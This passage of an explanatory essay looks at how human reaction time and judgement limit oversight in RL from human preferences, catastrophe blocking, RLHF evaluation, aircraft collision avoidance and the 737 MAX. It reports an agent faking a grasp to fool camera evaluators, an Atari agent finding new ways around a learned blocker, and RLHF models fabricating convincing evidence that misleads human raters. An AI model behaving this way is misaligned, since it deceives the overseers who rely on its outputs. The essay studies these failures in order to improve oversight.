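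People also press the wrong key. The training penalty for each comparison is −ln(p), where p is the probability that the model gave to the choice the person made. If the model scores one clip 10 points above the other and the person picks the lower one by mistake, p is about 0.00005 and the penalty is 10, so a single careless answer could distort the model. Christiano and colleagues therefore assumed that people answer at random 10 percent of the time, which changes the predicted probability from P to 0.9P + 0.05. The same mistake then has a probability of about 0.05 and a penalty of 3. This adjustment allows only for random errors, so if most people misjudge a clip in the same way, the reward model will learn their mistake as a preference.

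Contractors who had read a one- or two-sentence description of the task took 3 to 5 seconds per comparison and spent between 30 minutes and 5 hours on each task. On eight simulated robotics tasks, agents trained with 700 comparisons performed nearly as well as agents trained on the true reward. Seven Atari games were harder. With 5,500 comparisons, the agents improved on most of them but never got past the first level of Qbert, perhaps because short clips of that game are confusing.

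The best-known result is a backflip by a simulated one-legged robot. The researchers themselves made about 900 comparisons in less than an hour, while the agent gained about 70 hours of simulated experience. According to OpenAI's post about the work, *Learning from human preferences* (2017), the team also spent two hours writing a reward function by hand, and the resulting backflip was less elegant.

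Very short clips wasted people's effort, because even a short clip took some time to understand. Christiano and colleagues therefore looked for the shortest length at which judging time grew in proportion to the clip. They also found that people had to keep judging throughout training. When all the comparisons came from the beginning, an agent playing Pong sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score any, which led to very long rallies.

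### The hand that seemed to grasp

In another of the team's experiments, a simulated robot hand had to grasp an object while evaluators watched through a camera. The agent moved the hand between the camera and the object so that it only appeared to be holding the object, and the evaluators rewarded this as a grasp.

OpenAI dealt with the problem by adding thick white lines to the scene, which helped evaluators judge depth. Using more careful evaluators or taking a majority vote would probably not have helped much, because the picture contained too little information to tell a real grasp from a false one. The fix also depended on somebody noticing the trick, which is easier with one robot hand than with thousands of pages of text.

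### Blocking catastrophes by hand

Comparisons come after the agent has acted. That is harmless in a simulation, but a real robot that learns only from reward has to hit or nearly hit someone before it learns not to. In *Trial without Error*, Saunders, Sastry and colleagues (2017) tried to train agents without a single catastrophe by putting a person between the agent and the game.

The person saw the state of the game and the agent's next move. If the move was catastrophic, the person replaced it with a safe one, and the agent received a penalty. Each decision also became a training example for a second program, the Blocker, which learned to imitate the person. After about 4.5 hours the person stopped and the Blocker took over for another 12 to 24 hours of play.

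Since Atari games contain no real catastrophes, the researchers chose some:

| Game | Catastrophe | Result with blocking |
|---|---|---|
| Pong | The paddle goes near the bottom of the screen | None |
| Space Invaders | The agent shoots its own defensive barriers | None |
| Road Runner | The agent loses a life on Level 1 | Deaths per frame fell from 0.005 to 0.0001 |

Agents without oversight caused more than 10,000 catastrophes in each game.

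The researchers made allowances for human reaction time. In Pong, the person took an average of 0.8 seconds to process each observation. A game running at 60 frames a second advances 48 frames in that time, so they slowed the games down during human oversight and returned them to full speed for the Blocker. They also chose only catastrophes that a player can avoid at the last moment. Losing a point in Pong would not have qualified, because the decisive mistake may come hundreds of frames earlier. Saunders and colleagues accept that the method cannot work for inherently fast tasks.

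In Road Runner, an agent can score more by dying at the right moment and replaying part of Level 1 than by struggling through Level 2. The first Blocker stopped the usual way of doing this, but after 16 million frames the agent found another. It ran along the top of the screen to the right-hand corner and waited there for the Coyote to kill it. The Blocker had presumably seen too few examples of this. The researchers then checked its 20,000 training frames, spent 20 minutes correcting a few human labelling errors, and retrained it. The death rate fell by a factor of 20.

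The Blocker also had to stay in place after the agent had learned to avoid forbidden moves, because agents that received penalties but could still carry out those moves never stopped making them entirely. In Pong, this happened because an agent that had stopped making a bad move gradually forgot what it had learned about the move and tried it again.

### The labour cost of a rare catastrophe

Saunders and colleagues estimate the human time needed to train a Blocker as

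C = t × ρ × N

where t is the time a person takes per observation, ρ is the number of observations for each catastrophic one, and N is the number of catastrophic examples that the Blocker needs. An untrained Pong agent blundered constantly, so ρ was only 166:

C = 0.8 seconds × 166 × 120 = 15,936 seconds, or about 4.4 hours

Once the agent had learned to avoid the bottom of the screen, ρ rose to about 100,000. If the researchers had started with an agent that was already this careful, the cost would have been

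C = 0.8 seconds × 100,000 × 120 = 9.6 million seconds, or about 111 days

Teaching the agent one simple rule about a paddle would therefore take 111 days of continuous human review, or 333 eight-hour shifts. A faster reviewer would not make the method practical. Saunders and colleagues put the human minimum at 0.1 seconds per observation, and at that speed the review would still take two weeks of continuous work. They estimate at least a year for Montezuma's Revenge, where the agent might need 100 million frames to find every ledge it could fall from.

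The formula counts hours and assumes that the overseer stays attentive. In the common case, a catastrophe occurs every 133 seconds, or 27 times an hour, which is close to the signal rate in the classic vigilance experiments. In the rare case, one occurs every 22 hours. A tired overseer might well miss it, and the Blocker would then receive a catastrophe labelled as safe. The rare case therefore probably requires even more human labour than the formula suggests.

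The most direct way to reduce the human time required is to make catastrophes more common during training. In Space Invaders, an agent blocked from shooting the left-hand barrier stayed beside it, and the researchers estimated that they would need 70 hours to observe it enough at the other two barriers, so they started some games with the agent in the middle or on the right. Another option is to call a person only when the agent approaches danger, but the system that decides when to call must then never miss a dangerous situation. Robotics researchers have since moved in this direction. *UniIntervene++* (2026) notes that most earlier systems left the operator to monitor the robot, choose when to step in and supply the correction. Its method gives these jobs to a second learning agent and keeps human takeover as a fallback.

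### Three minutes to judge an answer

Chatbot developers adopted the comparison loop under the name reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare written answers instead of video clips, and many answers take far longer to check than a clip of a backflip.

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested whether RLHF makes a model's answers better or only more convincing. Thirty-five experienced readers judged answers to questions about long passages, with three minutes for each answer. Ten students with programming experience had ten minutes to decide whether each program was correct, and could run it on their own tests. Both groups earned more for correct judgements, and neither knew whether an answer or program came from the model before or after RLHF.

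The passages averaged about 5,000 tokens (word fragments), or roughly 3,700 words. Reading one in three minutes would take more than 1,200 words a minute, so evaluators could only search for the relevant part or rely on the model's argument.

The table shows how often evaluators accepted a wrong answer:

| Task and source of the training reward | Before RLHF | After RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| Passages; reward model fitted to human judgements of similar answers | 41.0% | 65.1% |
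| Passages; reward model fitted to general chatbot preferences | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs; reward for passing the two simplest tests | 29.6% | 47.9% |

In the first row, the evaluators' catch rate fell from 59 to 35 percent. Overall approval rose by 6 to 14 percentage points across the three set-ups, while the share of correct answers barely changed. A developer who looked only at approval would have concluded the model had improved.

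The evaluators tried just as hard after RLHF. They used their full three minutes on the passages in both conditions, and spent slightly longer on programs written after RLHF. But the model's wrong answers had changed with training. The model invented more plausible evidence, and its arguments contradicted themselves less often. Its programs were harder to read, and the faulty ones often passed every test an evaluator wrote.

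The result for programs calls for some caution, because the training targeted the evaluators' weakness more or less directly. Evaluators in a pilot study wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program, and Wen and colleagues modelled the training reward on this habit. The two reward models for passages were not designed this way, yet their results were at least as bad. When the researchers rewarded true correctness instead, the model's output misled people far less often, which suggests that the flawed reward caused the problem, not reinforcement learning itself.

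The models were small even by 2024 standards. The study did not vary the time limits, so it cannot show how much a longer deadline would have helped. Unlike the evaluators of the robot hand, these readers had the evidence in front of them, and they would presumably have caught more errors with an hour per passage.

### When help from another AI improves a judgement

Spending an hour on each answer is too expensive for most training, so researchers have tried giving evaluators an AI assistant. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, tested this at Google DeepMind on 1,918 sentences written by Gemini, the company's language model. Crowdworkers judged whether each sentence was factually accurate. An AI fact-checker was right 87.7 percent of the time, compared with 75.1 percent for individual people.

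Human raters could still improve the results, because the fact-checker's confidence was a fairly good guide to its accuracy. On the 280 sentences where its confidence was 62 percent or lower, the fact-checker was right 60.5 percent of the time, compared with 71.3 percent for a majority vote of human raters. Letting people decide only those sentences raised overall accuracy to 89.3 percent and cut their workload by 85 percent.

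Jain and colleagues then gave separate groups of raters different parts of the fact-checker's output. Search results with quoted evidence helped most. They raised raters' accuracy from 71.3 to 79.3 percent when the fact-checker's verdict was right, and did no measurable harm when it was wrong (64.0 percent, against 61.5 percent without help). Raters who also saw the reasoning and the verdict reached 86 percent when the fact-checker was right, but did significantly worse than unaided raters when it was wrong. These gains and losses roughly cancelled out. Warnings that the verdict might be incorrect did not prevent this over-reliance.

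When raters had evidence, the combined system reached 91.3 percent. Part of the improvement may have come from practice, since people from earlier rounds could take part again. In a later round, raters had become much better at the task without assistance. The evidence no longer helped them, and the version with reasoning, verdict and confidence made them worse. An assistant that helps new reviewers may therefore need to be changed or removed as they gain experience.

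Splitting the work by confidence fails when the AI is confidently wrong. Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, collected 1,886 difficult questions, including long reading passages, specialist science and conversations in which an AI might be deceiving someone. On the test questions used for combining judgements, a majority vote of crowdworkers was right 49.9 percent of the time and GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model, 68.9 percent. The best combination scored 69.3 percent, a gain too small for the study to detect reliably. The AI was wrong and the people right on only 8.9 percent of the questions, and the AI's confidence did little to identify them, doing no better than chance on the deception questions.

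On the questions where the AI was least confident, showing people its two most likely answers with short explanations raised their accuracy from 28.4 to 38.3 percent, just above the AI's own 37.7. Their accuracy rose by 17.4 points where the AI was right, but by only 5.3 points where it was wrong, a gain that was not statistically significant. Xu and colleagues call this over-reliance, but it would not count as over-reliance under the DeepMind study's stricter test, because people did no worse with the AI's help than they would have done alone.

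Xu and colleagues also had the AI break each question into smaller ones and pass the uncertain parts to people. Accuracy rose by 25 points on long reading passages, where the parts could stand alone, fell by 41.7 points on a set of graduate-level science questions, and did not change on detecting deception. For example, when a conversation was about gardening, the AI produced questions about gardening and did not ask anyone whether the speaker was trying to deceive.

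Results from legal work are more encouraging. A default judgment is a court ruling against someone who did not respond to a lawsuit, and reviewers must check whether each case meets a set of requirements. In *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026), unaided reviewers did worse than the AI assistant on every requirement, but reviewers who used the assistant matched or beat it on most. They caught most of its mistakes and gained more accuracy from its good advice than they lost from its bad advice. Checking one stated requirement at a time may be easier than judging a whole answer, but the study did not test that explanation.

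Another approach is debate, in which two AI systems argue opposite sides and a person decides. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) compared debate with a single AI adviser on claims about COVID-19. Accuracy rose from 63.2 to 70.1 percent among judges who read a debate, but fell from 61.4 to 60.0 percent among those with one adviser, who also tended to become more confident whether or not they were right. In the DeepMind study, a one-round debate neither helped nor misled raters, who may have ignored it.

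Two studies from October 2026 also reach different conclusions. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* is favourable to human judges, at least compared with weak AI ones. *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* is much less favourable. Its 369 human judges had to work out which side was accusing the real culprit in a story. They had to spend a minimum time on every turn, and the study excluded anyone who read faster than 400 words a minute, so skimming is unlikely to explain the result.

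### What remains unmeasured

*Cognitive Science*, a research agenda from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), treats systematic human error as an open problem for AI training. One of its questions is whether people should have more time to reflect. In an hour, a person can make 900 four-second comparisons or 20 three-minute ones, and researchers have not established which produces the safer model. AISI notes that it may be best to answer both very easy and very hard choices quickly, but it is unclear whether people judging AI output divide their time that way.

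Another question in the agenda is whether developers should give more weight to confident evaluators, or let evaluators discuss a case before they rate it. Confidence could be a poor guide. On Wen and colleagues' reading task, evaluators accepted more wrong answers with complete certainty after the model was trained with RLHF, so giving confident judgements more weight might have made the training signal worse. Discussion has a similar risk if everyone in the group has fallen for the same argument.

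AISI is also concerned about people who audit the work of AI systems that may be trying to cause harm. Nearly everything such an auditor sees will be fine, which makes it hard to stay attentive. The experiments above hardly test this, because overseers in Pong encountered a catastrophe every couple of minutes and DeepMind's fact-checker was wrong on two in five of the sentences where its confidence was lowest. AISI wants trials with human auditors to measure how the rarity of problems affects their judgement and what might counteract the effect.

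## Designing aircraft collision avoidance around the pilot's response time

Engineers who design collision avoidance systems have to include the pilot's delay in their calculations because nobody can slow down two airliners that are about to collide. Saunders and colleagues, by contrast, could slow down a game of Pong to suit the person overseeing it.

Large passenger and cargo aircraft worldwide carry TCAS II, the Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System, as a last safeguard when controllers and pilots have failed to keep aircraft apart. In 2009 the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) began formal research on a successor, ACAS X. Its engineers express their goals as penalties for undesirable outcomes, a computer works out the best advice for each situation, and people judge the results and revise the penalties. The pilot's reaction time is one input to this specification loop.

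### What TCAS II asks of a pilot

Kochenderfer, Holland and Chryssanthacopoulos (2012), in *Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance System*, describe how TCAS works. It sends radio queries to nearby aircraft and estimates their distance, bearing and altitude from the replies. If one of them might become a threat, the pilots hear "Traffic, traffic" and see it highlighted on a display. This traffic advisory gives them time to look for the other aircraft and get ready, but does not call for a manoeuvre. If the danger grows, they receive a resolution advisory to climb, descend, level off or keep their vertical speed within limits, but never to turn.

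To choose an advisory, TCAS extends both flight paths in straight lines. If the aircraft will soon pass too close, it simulates a climb and a descent. In both cases, it assumes that the pilot does nothing for 5 seconds and then accelerates up or down at 0.25 g. It picks the direction that gives more separation, then the gentlest vertical speed that gives enough.

Engineers count a near mid-air collision when two aircraft come within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically. Suppose two aircraft are level at the same altitude and one receives an advisory to climb at 1,500 feet per minute, or 25 feet per second. After the pilot's 5-second delay, the aircraft takes 3.1 seconds to reach that climb rate and gains 39 feet. Climbing the remaining 61 feet to reach 100 feet of separation takes another 2.4 seconds. The total is 10.5 seconds, nearly half of which is the pilot's delay. At a closing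 speed of 1,000 knots, the distance between the aircraft shrinks by almost three nautical miles in that time.

### The collision over Überlingen

On 1 July 2002, two aircraft with TCAS were converging over Überlingen in southern Germany. TCAS told one crew to climb and the other to descend. The first crew descended instead, because an air traffic controller had told them to. The second crew followed TCAS and also descended. The aircraft collided, and all 71 people on board died.

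The TCAS units on two aircraft exchange messages so that their advisories point in opposite directions. A controller's spoken instruction is outside this exchange, so a pilot who follows it instead of the advisory can undo the separation that the other pilot is trying to create. Under current guidance from IATA, the airlines' trade association, pilots must follow a resolution advisory even if it conflicts with a controller's instruction. TCAS can still give bad advice, but with this rule each crew knows what the other is supposed to do.

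People may not follow a priority rule. Kochenderfer and colleagues argue that TCAS could have prevented the collision if it had recognised that one crew was not complying and told the other to climb. Engineers later changed the logic to handle this situation, but TCAS is a large collection of hand-written rules that are slow to change. Holland, Kochenderfer and Olson (2013) report in *Optimizing the Next Generation Collision Avoidance System for Safe, Suitable, and Acceptable* that Version 7.1 took nearly six years to develop and validate, although it contained only a few changes.

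### Collision avoidance as a decision problem

ACAS X replaces most of those rules with a table that a computer calculates in advance. Engineers describe an encounter as a Markov decision process, a mathematical model of repeated choices with uncertain results. It has four parts:

- **States** describe the situation at one moment, including the aircraft's relative position, their speeds and the current advisory. The model may need as many as 10 million.
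- **Actions** are the advisories that ACAS X can issue, including none.
- **Transition probabilities** give the chance of each possible next state. They allow for changes in either aircraft's path and for a pilot who responds late.
- **Costs** are large for a near collision and small for an alert. Reversing an advisory or demanding a faster climb costs extra, and ending an alert earns a small reward.

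The expected cost of taking action a in state s is

Q(s, a) = C(s, a) + Σ P(s′ | s, a) × V(s′)

where C is the immediate cost, P is the probability of moving to state s′, and V(s′) is the expected cost of the best action from there. This formula needs the value of later states first, so the computer starts at the moment of closest approach and works backwards. The method is called dynamic programming. It accounts for every possible path without listing them, which would be hopeless because there are more paths than particles in the universe. An ordinary desktop computer of the time filled the table in about ten minutes.

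In flight, ACAS X updates its estimate of the situation every second. To account for sensor error, it keeps a weighted set of possible states and uses the table to find the best advisory across them.

### How the cost of an alert changes its timing

A toy example with three decisions shows how the penalties work. Two aircraft are on a collision course. Every ten seconds, the other aircraft has a 50 percent chance of turning away by itself. An alert fails 1 percent of the time if issued 30 seconds before the collision, 2 percent at 20 seconds, and 10 percent at 10 seconds, because some pilots respond too late. A collision carries a penalty of 1,000.

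The table gives the expected cost of each choice for alert costs of 10 and 100. The calculation starts with the top row and uses the lower cost in each row to calculate the row below.

| Time left | Alert cost 10: alert now | Alert cost 10: wait | Alert cost 100: alert now | Alert cost 100: wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 s | **10 + 100 = 110** | ½ × 1,000 = 500 | **100 + 100 = 200** | ½ × 1,000 = 500 |
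| 20 s | **10 + 20 = 30** | ½ × 110 = 55 | 100 + 20 = 120 | **½ × 200 = 100** |
| 30 s | 10 + 10 = 20 | **½ × 30 = 15** | 100 + 10 = 110 | **½ × 100 = 50** |

With the lower penalty for alerting, the best policy is to wait at 30 seconds and alert at 20. With the higher penalty, it is better to wait until 10 seconds. In 1,000 such encounters, the first policy produces 500 alerts and 10 collisions, while the second produces 250 alerts and 25 collisions.

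Slower pilots have the opposite effect and require earlier alerts. If every pilot takes ten seconds longer to respond, an alert at 30 seconds fails 2 percent of the time, one at 20 seconds fails 10 percent of the time, and one at 10 seconds does nothing. With the penalty for an alert still at 100, alerting at 10 seconds has a total penalty of 100 + 500 = 600, compared with 500 for waiting. Waiting is now better at 10 seconds because an alert would only disturb the pilot. At 20 seconds, the penalty is 200 for alerting and 250 for waiting, so the alert moves back to 20 seconds.

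Kochenderfer and colleagues also found that, in a simplified version of ACAS X where the pilot always takes exactly 5 seconds to respond, the best choice in the last 5 seconds before a potential collision is not to issue an alert. The full model assigns probabilities to many different delays, so a late alert may still be worthwhile. Another result surprised people who had worked on TCAS for years. When two aircraft are at nearly the same altitude, it can be better to wait and see which one ends up higher, since an early alert might send the pilot the wrong way.

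### Nine rounds of tuning

How heavily to penalise an alert is a human judgement. An ACAS X engineer told the Flight Safety Foundation that his team could design a perfectly safe system that alerted pilots all the time, but that it would not be suitable for operation. It would probably not stay safe for long either, since pilots would learn to ignore the alerts. More than 80 percent of TCAS alerts in US monitoring data came from normal, safe operations. About half came from aircraft passing each other with a planned vertical separation of 500 feet.

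Holland and colleagues spent fifteen months tuning ACAS X over nine rounds. In each round, they recalculated the table and tested it in simulated encounters. They used recordings of more than 100,000 real encounters to see how the system would behave in ordinary traffic. Near collisions are too rare for recordings alone to provide a measure of safety, so they also generated millions of encounters from a statistical model of US airspace. They compared the results with those of TCAS, ranked the problems and changed the costs.

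The first version reversed its advisories nearly five times as often as TCAS. In one encounter, it changed the direction of its advisory ten times in 21 seconds and still failed to keep the aircraft apart. A pilot would have heard contradictory commands, each replaced before the pilot could follow it. This behaviour followed from the penalties the optimiser had been given, so the engineers raised the penalty for a first reversal and made the penalty for any further reversal infinite.

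Early versions of ACAS X alerted less often than TCAS but more often issued commands to climb or descend. The engineers added a penalty that grew with the difference between the aircraft's current vertical speed and the advised one. ACAS X then replaced many of these commands with advice to level off, which pilots often intended to do anyway.

By the ninth round, the risk of a near collision with ACAS X was 1.48 percent of the risk with no system, which is 59 percent lower than the 3.60 percent for TCAS. Disruptive alerts fell by 28 percent and reversals by about two-thirds. The paper gives two figures for the drop in total alerts, 50 and 59 percent. Advisories that later had to be strengthened rose by 6 percent, because ACAS X tries the mildest safe advice first. This bothers pilots less, but when an advisory is strengthened, the system relies on them to respond promptly twice.

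Optimisation cannot account for what the engineers left out of the model. Kochenderfer and colleagues found that an earlier version issued 38 percent more advisories than TCAS when aircraft approached parallel runways. Their model did not include these approaches, in which aircraft fly close together on purpose, so the team developed a separate table for them.

People had trouble judging even short logical formulas in the experiments described earlier, and nobody could check a table of this size by reading it. The ACAS X engineers instead looked at plots of its advice and inspected hundreds of encounters by hand, especially those where ACAS X and TCAS behaved differently. When they found a bad pattern, they described it in general terms and searched for it automatically in the rest of the data.

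They also had a flight simulator in which pilots could try different versions of the logic. In a related study summarised by the FAA (2013), pilots and controllers watched videos of horizontal advisories, which tell a pilot to turn, in busy New York airspace. The pilots generally found the advisories acceptable. But watching a video is a weak test of what someone would do in a cockpit, and the pilots in the false engine alert experiment acted differently from how they said they would.

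### The standard pilot and the pilots on radar

The international standard for pilot response covers later advisories as well as the first. *Pilot TCAS RA compliance tool* describes the assumptions for later ones:

| Advisory | Delay | Acceleration |
|---|---|---|
| First | 5 s | 0.25 g |
| Later | 2.5 s | 0.25 g |
| Later, with a reversed or increased rate | 2.5 s | 0.35 g |

The shorter delay makes sense for a pilot who is already watching the display and flying the manoeuvre. It may be optimistic for a reversal, because the pilot must stop one manoeuvre and begin the opposite one. Holland and colleagues note that pilots find reversals surprising and may hesitate to follow them.

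EUROCONTROL, the European air traffic organisation, used radar recordings to check how pilots respond in practice. According to Drozdowski (2020), in *TCAS pilot compliance assessment based on radar data*, the study covered a year and about 9 million flight hours. *Assessment of Pilot Compliance with TCAS RA Using Radar Data* summarises the results from two methods of classifying responses:

| Time after advisory | Flown at the required rate (Method A / B) | Opposite response (Method A / B) |
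|---|---|---|
| 8 s | 38% / 55% | 34% / 1% |
| 12 s | 55% / 54% | 17% / 1% |

The standard pilot in the climb example would reach the required speed after 8.1 seconds, so the first row is a strict test. The methods give very different results for opposite responses, probably largely because Method B allows for the time an aircraft needs to change its vertical speed. An aircraft that was descending when it received a climb advisory may still be descending 8 seconds later even though its pilot has begun to pull up. At 12 seconds, however, both methods show that pilots had flown only a little over half of the advisories as required.

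Radar cannot show why pilots responded as they did. Some may have seen the other aircraft and decided that there was no danger, and others responded in the right direction but too weakly. HindSight, EUROCONTROL's safety magazine, reports that 66 percent of advisories told pilots to level off. Older versions of TCAS gave this instruction as "Adjust vertical speed, adjust". According to OPSGROUP, an organisation for flight crews and operators, many crews responded by increasing their vertical speed instead of reducing it. The phrase did not specify which way to adjust, so pilots had to work that out from the display in the limited time they had to respond.

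These figures affect how reliable the 59 percent reduction is. Holland and colleagues tested both systems with a standard model of pilot response, and planned further tests with more varied models. If many real pilots respond late or weakly, both systems will prevent fewer collisions than the simulations suggest. ACAS X should lose less of its benefit because its table allows for a range of delays, but the 59 percent figure does not show this. Boeing's assessment of the MCAS flight-control software on the 737 MAX later showed that a few seconds' difference in an assumed response time can matter a great deal.

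### What the proofs assumed about the pilot

Simulation covers only the encounters someone generates. In *Formal Verification of ACAS X, an Industrial Airborne Collision Avoidance System*, Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues (2015) set out to check the advice at every point in the table. They worked with the ACAS X developers, who could change the system in response to the findings.

For each advisory, they calculated a safe region, the set of positions and speeds from which a pilot who follows the advisory will avoid a near collision. During the delay, the pilot may do anything within a limit, including accelerate the wrong way at up to g/3. After the delay, the pilot must accelerate in the right direction at 0.25 g or more until the aircraft reaches the advised speed. They then used a proof tool to show that no near collision can occur if the aircraft starts inside the region and the pilot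 keeps to these rules.

The period before the pilot complies can use up a lot of height. If a pilot in level flight receives a climb advisory, the worst case is a loss of

½ × w × t² + (w × t)² / 2a

where t is the delay, w is the wrong-way acceleration and a is the acceleration once the pilot complies. The first term is the height lost during the delay and the second is the height lost while the aircraft stops descending. With w = g/3 and a = g/4, a 3-second delay costs about 113 feet before the aircraft begins to climb. A 5-second delay costs about 313 feet. The loss grows with the square of the delay, so two extra seconds nearly triple it.

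The researchers compared the safe regions with the advice at all 648.6 billion points in the table. They counted a point as a counterexample when the advice was outside its safe region and another advisory would have been safe. With a 3-second pilot delay, 2.3 percent of the points, or about 15 billion, were counterexamples. Some of the other 97.7 percent were also unsafe, because no available advisory met the conditions there.

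In one counterexample, an aircraft is climbing at 3,000 feet per minute towards another that is 1,200 feet above it and descending at the same rate. If both continue, they cross in altitude well before they meet and pass about 1,000 feet apart. ACAS X instead instructs the first pilot not to climb. The pilot levels off at once, and about 20 seconds later the other aircraft comes within 67 feet vertically, much closer than if the pilot had ignored the advice. The cause was largely a poor estimate of when the aircraft would meet, which the developers then began improving.

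In another counterexample, ACAS X issues no advisory when two aircraft are closing at 2,350 feet per second and will be in horizontal conflict in about 7 seconds. If it waits one more second to tell the pilot to descend, the advisory comes too late. A pilot who takes 3 seconds to respond then has only about 3 seconds left, which is not enough to avoid a near collision. This case involves an extreme climb of 10,000 feet per minute, so it may be very rare in practice.

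The ACAS X designers objected that many of the counterexamples were false alarms. The first proofs assumed that the pilot would follow one advisory forever, but ACAS X often starts with mild advice and strengthens it later if necessary. *A Formally Verified Hybrid System for Safe Advisories in the Next-Generation Airborne* (Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues, 2016) therefore introduced a weaker condition. An advisory is "safeable" if it is already safe or a later advisory can still make it safe. This second test looks for situations that no later advisory can make safe. With a 3-second delay and the same limit on wrong-way acceleration, it found 278 million counterexamples.

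A longer delay did not always produce more counterexamples. Under the new condition, the number fell from 353 million with an immediate response to 139 million with a 1-second delay, then rose to 545 million at 5 seconds. But the number of situations with no provably safe option rose steadily, from 11.0 to 13.1 billion. These do not count as counterexamples, since ACAS X had no better advice to give. The drop in counterexamples at 1 second therefore does not mean that a slightly slower pilot makes the system safer, because the delay also leaves the pilot with fewer safe options.

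The proofs assume perfect sensors and an intruder that flies in a straight line, and the comparison did not check the advice that ACAS X interpolates between points in the table. The developers had also found the faulty "do not climb" behaviour independently through simulation, but the exhaustive comparison gave them many difficult cases for further tests. Cleaveland, Mitsch and Platzer (2021), in *Formally Verified Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance Games in ACAS X*, later addressed the straight-line assumption by treating the encounter as a game in which the other aircraft can also manoeuvre.

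### Letting the aircraft fly the advisory

With ordinary TCAS, the pilot is in the loop, because the aircraft does not manoeuvre until the pilot acts. IATA's guidance tells pilots to disconnect the autopilot and fly the advisory themselves. On the Airbus A380 and A350, however, the autopilot can carry out the climb or descent. Airbus was partly concerned that pilots would respond too slowly or incorrectly, according to 50skyshades' *Risks from in flight pilot error persist*. The autopilot's manoeuvre is then pre-authorised, and the pilot is on the loop.

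SESAR JU, a European partnership for air traffic research, studied the effect of having the autopilot respond to advisories on every type of aircraft with TCAS. It found benefits when the automatic response began within 4 seconds, at least a second faster than the standard pilot is expected to respond. An autopilot also flies the advisory as issued, which the pilots recorded on radar often failed to do.

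Automating the response makes faulty advisories more serious. A pilot who receives the faulty "do not climb" advisory might see the other aircraft and keep climbing, against the rules, but an autopilot will level off. However, an autopilot will also follow a correct advisory when a confused or distracted pilot would not, and the radar data suggest that pilots' failure to follow correct advisories is the more common problem.

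The case for executing advisories automatically is stronger for unmanned aircraft, because a remote pilot has no view from the cockpit and the radio link adds delay. MGHPCC's *ACAS X*, a page from a Massachusetts computing centre, lists versions for large unmanned aircraft (ACAS Xu) and small ones (sXu), as well as for airliners (Xa) and for helicopters and urban air mobility (Xr). An unmanned aircraft can carry out an advisory without waiting for its remote pilot, but it is unclear how many do so in routine service. Some Airbus airliners already carry out advisories automatically, but airliners generally still rely on a pilot to respond within 5 seconds.

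## The Boeing 737 MAX: a safety assessment that assumed a quick pilot

The ACAS X table allows for pilots who respond late, but Boeing's safety assessment of the 737 MAX assumed that pilots would recognise a fault in a flight-control function called MCAS and counter it within seconds. Two MAX aircraft crashed after faulty sensor readings activated MCAS. Lion Air flight 610 fell into the Java Sea on 29 October 2018, killing all 189 people on board, and Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 crashed shortly after leaving Addis Ababa on 10 March 2019, killing all 157.

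### What MCAS did

The MAX has larger engines than earlier 737s. Boeing found during early design that these engines pushed the nose up when the angle of attack, the angle between the wing and the oncoming air, was already high. A wing stalls if this angle gets too large. The Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) brought the nose down by tilting the horizontal stabilizer, the small wing at the tail. According to the *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report* (2019) by KNKT, Indonesia's accident investigation agency, Boeing needed MCAS partly so that the MAX would handle like older 737s and pilots could switch to it without simulator training.

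MCAS could activate only when the pilots were flying by hand with the flaps retracted. The aircraft had two angle-of-attack sensors, one on each side, but MCAS used only one on each flight. If that sensor read too high, MCAS pushed the nose down even when the aircraft was flying normally.

Pilots could stop or reverse the movement with electric switches on the control wheel. They normally use these switches to trim the aircraft, which means setting the stabilizer so that they don't have to keep pushing or pulling on the control column. But using the switches also reset MCAS, which tilted the stabilizer again five seconds later if the sensor still read high.

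In the first design, MCAS could tilt the stabilizer by at most 0.6° per activation. Flight tests showed that this was too little at low speed, and in March 2016 Boeing raised the low-speed limit to 2.5°. The stabilizer can move only 4.2° in the nose-down direction, so two uncorrected activations could take it to the end of its travel.

A partial correction could be worse than none. Suppose the stabilizer has the full 4.2° of travel available, and the pilot trims back 1° after each activation. The first activation moves the stabilizer 2.5°, and the pilot reduces this to 1.5°. The second takes it to 4°, and the pilot reduces it to 3°. The third takes it to the 4.2° limit. If the pilot never touched the trim switches, MCAS would not reset, and the pilot would have to hold the aircraft against only a single 2.5° movement.

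Boeing told the FAA's flight test staff about the higher limit but did not update the stabilizer safety assessment, so KNKT thinks the FAA's flight-control specialists may not have known about it. Also in March 2016, Boeing proposed leaving MCAS out of the pilots' manual, and the FAA agreed. Pilots were therefore on the loop without knowing that MCAS existed.

### How the hazard rating depended on the pilot

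Before an aircraft can enter service, its manufacturer lists what could go wrong and rates how severe each failure would be. The rating determines how rare the failure has to be and how closely engineers must analyse it. Boeing rated an unwanted MCAS activation in normal flight as "major", which is less serious than "hazardous" or "catastrophic". A "major" rating meant the failure could increase the crew's workload or reduce their control of the aircraft.

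The "major" rating depended on how the pilots would respond. If they recognise the fault and correct it promptly, it adds a few seconds of work, but otherwise it can destroy the aircraft. A "major" rating required neither two sensors nor the detailed failure analyses that might have shown how much depended on a single sensor.

KNKT gives the permitted failure rates as one in 100,000 flight hours for a major failure and one in 10 million for a hazardous one. It estimated that the MAX fleet had flown 500,000 hours by the Lion Air crash. With two sensors per aircraft, one failure is a rate of one per million sensor hours, which is a tenth of the limit for a major failure but ten times the limit for a hazardous one. A rate based on one failure is very uncertain, and Boeing's longer record for the 737 was better, with 25 false stall warnings, mostly from these sensors, in over 240 million flight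 hours. That is about one in 10 million, which would still have left no margin under a hazardous rating.

### Where the few seconds came from

KNKT writes that Boeing followed FAA guidance in assuming that a crew would respond within 3 seconds to a change in flight condition. ThePrint, a news site, reports the assumption as one second to recognise the failure and three more to react. The rules and guidance behind it had several purposes:

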